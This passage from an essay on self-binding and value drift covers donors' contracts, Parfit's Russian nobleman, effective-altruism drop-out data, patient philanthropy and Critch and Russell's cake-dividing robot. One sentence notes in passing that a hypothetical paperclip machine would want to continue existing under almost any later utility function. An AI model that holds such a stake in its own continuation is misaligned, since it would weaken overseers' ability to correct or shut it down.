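If breaking the contract carries a penalty, Fernando will keep it only if the penalty is at least 150 units. A penalty of 120 would still support a less generous contract, with 80 units for the children and 120 for charity. If the penalty is 100 or less, charity can't get more than it would from a gift today, so there is no point in waiting. If his later self might escape the penalty and leave charity with nothing, the 150-unit contract is worth signing only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of holding.

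A promise to himself won't help Fernando. As Sidgwick notes in *Methods of Ethics*, a person who receives a promise can cancel it, so Fernando could cancel his own at seventy. Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command* discusses people who would choose differently if they could make the final decision early and rule out a change of mind. His examples include panic, stage fright and spending binges, which pass quickly, like the pianist's wish for a second glass. Fernando's change will last, so he needs an arrangement that works even if he never comes to approve of it.

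He could put the money in a trust, which makes someone else its legal owner and requires them to pay it out on his terms. He could use an account that releases the children's share only after charity has received its own. Or he could sign a contract with a third party who can sue him if he breaks it. At seventy he would gain 150 units by escaping the contract, so if the third party were a friend, he could offer them 20 units to overlook the breach and both would profit. The charity would be a safer third party, because it would want at least 150 units to release him.

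*Contract & the Problem of Fickle People*, a 2018 law article, links the power to make binding promises to people's ability to shape their own lives, but points out that each promise also takes away choices they may later want.

The paperclip machine's locked account works as a reward, and the forum reply that proposed it also suggests a threat. The machine could pay someone to destroy it if it makes too few paperclips, since it would want to continue existing under almost any later utility function.

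Threats are riskier for people, because resentment can make their values change sooner. Suppose a donor wants to make one gift a year for ten years, but has a 10% chance each year of losing the wish to give. She can expect to make about 5.9 gifts. If the threat of a penalty forces her to give for the first five years and doesn't affect her values, she can expect to make 7.2. But if resentment doubles her yearly chance of change to 20%, she can again expect only 5.9. Over twenty years, with the same resentment, the threat would reduce her expected gifts from 7.9 to 6.3.

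### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Parfit's best-known example of a person binding a later self, quoted in *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989), involves a young Russian with socialist ideals. He will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he later begs her to agree. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist.

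In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. She refuses because she believes that only the young man could release her from the promise.

Parfit thinks she is right, because people make promises to selves, and how far a promise binds depends on how closely the present self is connected to the earlier one. The middle-aged man has changed so much that he counts as someone else for this purpose. His wife is like a person who made a promise to a friend who has since died. Sidgwick also thought such promises raise a special difficulty, because nobody is left to cancel them.

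Beck replies that Parfit applies his principle to only one side. If the older man is a different self and can't release the wife, then the younger man had no right to sign away land that would belong to that other self. Beck adds that the wife will have changed over twenty years too, so she may no longer be bound by her promise. And if losing one's ideals is like dying, she is now a widow, while the document requires a wife's consent. Parfit could answer that the connections between earlier and later selves have only weakened. But then the husband keeps some right to release her, just as she keeps some duty to refuse, and Beck sees no clear way to weigh one against the other.

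Beck's objection damages the nobleman's case more than Fernando's. The nobleman gave away an inheritance he hadn't yet received, whereas Fernando would be putting his own money in a trust. People regularly give away what they own without the agreement of their later selves.

A simpler answer is that the nobleman is the same person throughout, so he can release his wife whenever he likes. This makes her promise almost useless, since she made it in case he later asked her to break it. But people seem able to give up the power to release someone. If I hand a friend my car keys before a party and tell her not to return them whatever I say, she should refuse if I ask for them at midnight. On this view, the wife can be bound to refuse even though her husband is still the same person. But the cases differ because I will thank my friend in the morning, while the nobleman may resent his wife for the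 rest of his life.

Her decision should also depend on why he changed his mind. If he has learned that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year, the young man would presumably have wanted her to consent, but if he has only grown used to comfort, the young man would have wanted her to refuse. He could have asked her to promise to consent only for a reason that he would have accepted when he signed. Marta would have liked such a contract but had nobody to judge whether her change of taste was a discovery, whereas the nobleman's wife knows him well enough to try to judge his change of mind.

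The wider public can also hold someone to a pledge, though less precisely. The Prindle Institute (2022) compares the nobleman to Bill Gates, and suggests that Gates made his plans to give away his fortune so public in order to pressure his future self. No particular person can release him from such a pledge, although he can't be forced to keep it.

### Growth, drift and the price of a lock

A donor can usually give money now, keep it and give later, or lock it up for charity. The choice depends on how fast the money grows, how likely the donor is to stop wanting to give it, and how much locking it up costs.

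Suppose the money grows by 5% a year, and each year there is a 10% chance that the donor stops caring about charity for good. A unit of money becomes 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63 units, in ten years. The donor still has the aim with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. By present values, a unit left free for ten years is therefore worth

1.63 × 0.35 ≈ 0.57.

Giving one unit of money now is worth 1. If a lock never fails but costs 20% of the money, locking the unit up and giving it later is worth 0.8 × 1.63 ≈ 1.30, so the donor should pay for the lock and wait.

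Without a lock, waiting is better than giving now only if the donor's yearly chance of losing the aim is below about 4.8%, as with the paperclip machine. Over ten years, buying the lock is better than leaving the money free if that yearly chance is above about 2.2%, because the total chance of losing the aim is then more than 20%. The lock isn't worth buying for a short wait, because at 5% growth the money takes almost five years to earn back the lock's cost.

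These figures hold only if a unit of money will do as much good in ten years as it does today. If the cost of doing the same good rises by 3% a year, the locked unit is worth only 0.97, and the donor should give now.

They also assume that any change in the donor's values is a loss. Suppose instead that some changes are improvements by standards the donor would accept on reflection, and that after such a change the donor would find a use for the money worth twice as much as the original charity. The lock would then prevent a better gift. If half of all possible changes are like this, a unit left free is worth far more.

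| | Every change is a loss | Half the changes are improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Give now | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the money free for ten years | 0.57 | 1.63 |
| Lock it up for ten years | 1.30 | 1.30 |

The donor should leave the money free if more than about 35% of possible changes would be improvements.

A less restrictive commitment can avoid much of this conflict. A donor-advised fund is an account run by a charity. The donor gives up the money at once but can recommend later which charities should receive it. Joey Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, recommends these funds to people who want to give but haven't decided where. A donor who learns that one charity does more good than another can still act on it, but can't spend the money on a bigger house. The donor also can't take the money back after wisely deciding not to give it to charity, for example because a relative needs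 expensive care.

### How often donors change

Most of the evidence about how often donors lose their aims comes from effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give and work where they can do the most good. Savoie looked at 38 people he met in his first year in the movement. Sixteen of them had been giving about half their income or making a similar commitment of effort, and nine were still doing so about five years later. The other 22 had been giving about 10% or the equivalent, and eight were still doing so. He reports that most of those he spoke to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

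Todd (2020) collected other estimates in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*. Of the 69 people on the list for a 2014 retreat, about ten had dropped out six years later. About 1,500 people took a survey of the movement in 2014, but only 885 people in the 2018 survey said they had joined by 2014, which suggests that about 40% had left.

Members of Giving What We Can pledge to give at least 10% of their income. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) finds that only about 30% of pledgers record donations on the organisation's platform five years after they start. Those who continue give about as much as before, so the average per pledger falls mainly because people stop.

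If we assume that the yearly chance of dropping out is constant, we can apply the ten-year sum to each group.

| Group | Share lost | Implied yearly chance | Worth of 1 left free for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie: half-income donors who gave less | 7 of 16 in five years | 11% | 0.52 |
| Savoie: half-income donors who stopped entirely | about 2 of 16 in five years | 2.6% | 1.25 |
| Savoie: 10% donors who gave less | 14 of 22 in five years | 18% | 0.22 |
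| Todd: people on the 2014 retreat list | about 10 of 69 in six years | 2.6% | 1.25 |
| Todd: survey respondents | about 40% in four years | 12% | 0.45 |
| Whitfield: pledgers not recording donations | about 70% in five years | 21% | 0.15 |

The first two rows describe the same sixteen people. Savoie estimated that about three quarters of the half-income donors who cut back were still giving about 10%. Whether a donor like them should give now or wait depends on whether we count them as lost.

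The other figures have similar problems. Savoie's sample is people he knew and kept in touch with, and he suspects he lost touch with those who left the movement. Whitfield can't see donations that pledgers don't record, and recording them is optional. Some pledgers may never have recorded a donation, in which case the 70% isn't a fall from full participation. But when the organisation surveyed pledgers who don't record donations, it found little sign that most of them were giving.

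None of these studies measures values directly. A reader of Savoie's post points out that someone who moves to a new city may care as much as before but find it harder to act. That difference is important for a donor with savings, because a person who has stopped volunteering might still give away money set aside for charity, while someone still active in the movement might spend it on a wedding.

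Todd expects the yearly chance of dropping out to fall the longer someone stays. For highly committed people, his example is a 10% chance of leaving in the first five years and 7% in the next five. A unit left free for ten years is then worth about 1.36, slightly better than paying 20% for a lock. For pledgers with little other involvement, he guesses that 40% leave in the first five years. Even if the chance halves after that, the unit is worth only about 0.78.

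The rate at which people leave a group can fall even if no one's commitment grows stronger. Suppose half of a group never change, and the other half each have a 20% chance of leaving every year. The group's average rate starts at 10% and falls because those most likely to leave go first. After ten years, about 55% remain, compared with 35% if everyone had faced a constant 10% chance. A new donor who doesn't know which half they belong to should value the free unit at 0.90 rather than 0.57. If they are still giving five years later, they will have learned that they probably belong to the half that doesn't change.

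A trial period could help a donor find out sooner whether they will keep up a giving pledge. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that people who start with a temporary pledge and then take the 10% pledge are much more likely than the average pledger to keep it up. The trial may strengthen their commitment, or it may filter out people who would have stopped.

### Waiting for other donors to spend

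Donors also have to consider what others will fund. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2024) models two funders who support the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything at first while the patient one invests, and later the patient funder pays for everything.

A small donor can sometimes do much more good by waiting. Suppose a large foundation spends 10% of its fund on a cause each year, and the rest grows by 5%. The fund and its yearly spending then both shrink by 5.5% a year, so after twenty years the foundation spends about a third as much as at the start. If each 1% increase in spending always does the same amount of good, an extra pound after twenty years does about 3.1 times as much good as a pound today. A small donor whose money also grows by 5% a year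 has 2.65 times as much to give by then, so waiting multiplies the good done by about 8.2.

But this calculation leaves out changes in the donor's values. Trammell takes each funder's total budget for the cause as fixed. If our small donor leaves the money uncommitted and has a 10% chance each year of abandoning the cause, the chance of still supporting it after twenty years is 12%. Multiplying 8.2 by 12% gives about 1, so the benefit of waiting disappears. The patient donor therefore needs a reliable way to commit the money more than most people do.

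The impatient funder may also take advantage of the patient one. In Trammell's model, it spends faster at the start because it knows the patient funder will pay later. Even so, *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) concludes that under standard assumptions patient donors should invest most of their money in most circumstances.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that recipients could invest the money themselves. If a donor gives $10 billion to poor people today and they put it in an index fund, it can grow as fast as it would if the donor invested it. If they would rather spend it now, a donor who waits overrules them. A defender of waiting can reply that people tend to give too little weight to their descendants, who would benefit from the delay. The dispute resembles the one between Fernando's two selves, except that the people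 who would prefer to have the money now don't own it.

The law limits how long donors can wait. Under the traditional common-law rule against perpetuities, an interest in a private trust is void if it might first take effect more than 21 years after the death of the last relevant person who was alive when the trust began. Many places have relaxed or abolished the rule. Fernando's thirty-year contract would rarely come near this limit, but a trust for his distant descendants might. Charitable trusts can usually last indefinitely, but if the original purpose becomes impossible to carry out, courts can override the donor's earlier instructions and redirect the money, as the nobleman's wife refused to do.

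Minimum-spending rules affect charitable money sooner. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so at 5% growth they can't accumulate much. Donor-advised funds have no such federal minimum. A bill that two senators introduced in 2021 would have imposed payout requirements on these funds, partly in response to complaints that donors were withholding money from charity. Trammell calculates that when impatient funders control nearly all the money for a cause, a minimum payout can be almost as bad for a small patient donor as having the money confiscated.

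### Agreements that shift their priorities

When a fund or institution moves money from one cause to another, its founders may have agreed on the change in advance, even if outsiders suspect that its values have drifted. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that when the parties to an agreement hold different beliefs, an efficient agreement usually has to shift its priorities as evidence comes in. An agreement is efficient in this sense if no other policy would raise one party's expected utility without lowering another's, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

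In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

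No fixed pair of weights on their utilities would produce this policy. If Alice's utility has weight r and Bob's has weight 1 − r, giving her the whole cake scores 30r and cutting it in half scores 20. The robot gives her everything only if r is at least 2/3, and the cake's colour doesn't affect the scores.

Critch and Russell's theorem says how the weights must change. After an observation o, an efficient agent chooses the action that maximises

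w₁P₁(o)E₁(U₁) + w₂P₂(o)E₂(U₂).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(o) is the probability the first party assigned in advance to the agent's observation o, and E₁(U₁) is that party's expected utility given o. The second party's terms are defined the same way. The weights shift towards whichever party predicted the observation better.

The proof starts from the fact that an efficient policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of the parties' initial expected utilities. Each party's expected utility is an average over everything the agent might observe, weighted by how likely that party initially thinks each observation is. The agent's action after seeing a red cake therefore has a weight of 0.9 in Alice's expected utility and 0.1 in Bob's. If each party starts with a weight of 0.5 in the sum, giving Alice the whole red cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while cutting it in half scores 0.45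 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.

The robot is carrying out the plan that both parties preferred at the start, although someone who saw only the red cake might think it had come to favour Alice. It has learned something that the plan made relevant, whereas Maya and Tom abandoned their plan to wait for 13 units without learning anything new.

Bob will still want to get out of the agreement once he sees the red cake. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled, so Bob needs the same kind of enforcement as Fernando's later self.

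It is also doubtful that the bet makes Alice and Bob better off. Each expects 27, but whatever the colour, one gets 30 and the other nothing, whereas cutting the cake would give them 40 between them. They agree to the bet only because they disagree about the colour, much as Maura and Noni each wanted to see *Washington* because they disagreed about what kind of film it was. On Pettigrew's approach, the robot would combine their beliefs before choosing, and if it weighted them equally, it would cut the cake in half.

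When the parties share the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to every observation, so the theorem requires fixed weights. Harsanyi had already analysed this case. When Fernando writes his contract at forty, he has only one set of beliefs and uses it for both selves, so his later self can't appeal to the theorem to claim a larger share for the children. But if Fernando and Franklin pooled their savings and made different predictions about the next thirty years, they could agree in advance to give more to the favourite cause of whoever turned out to be right.
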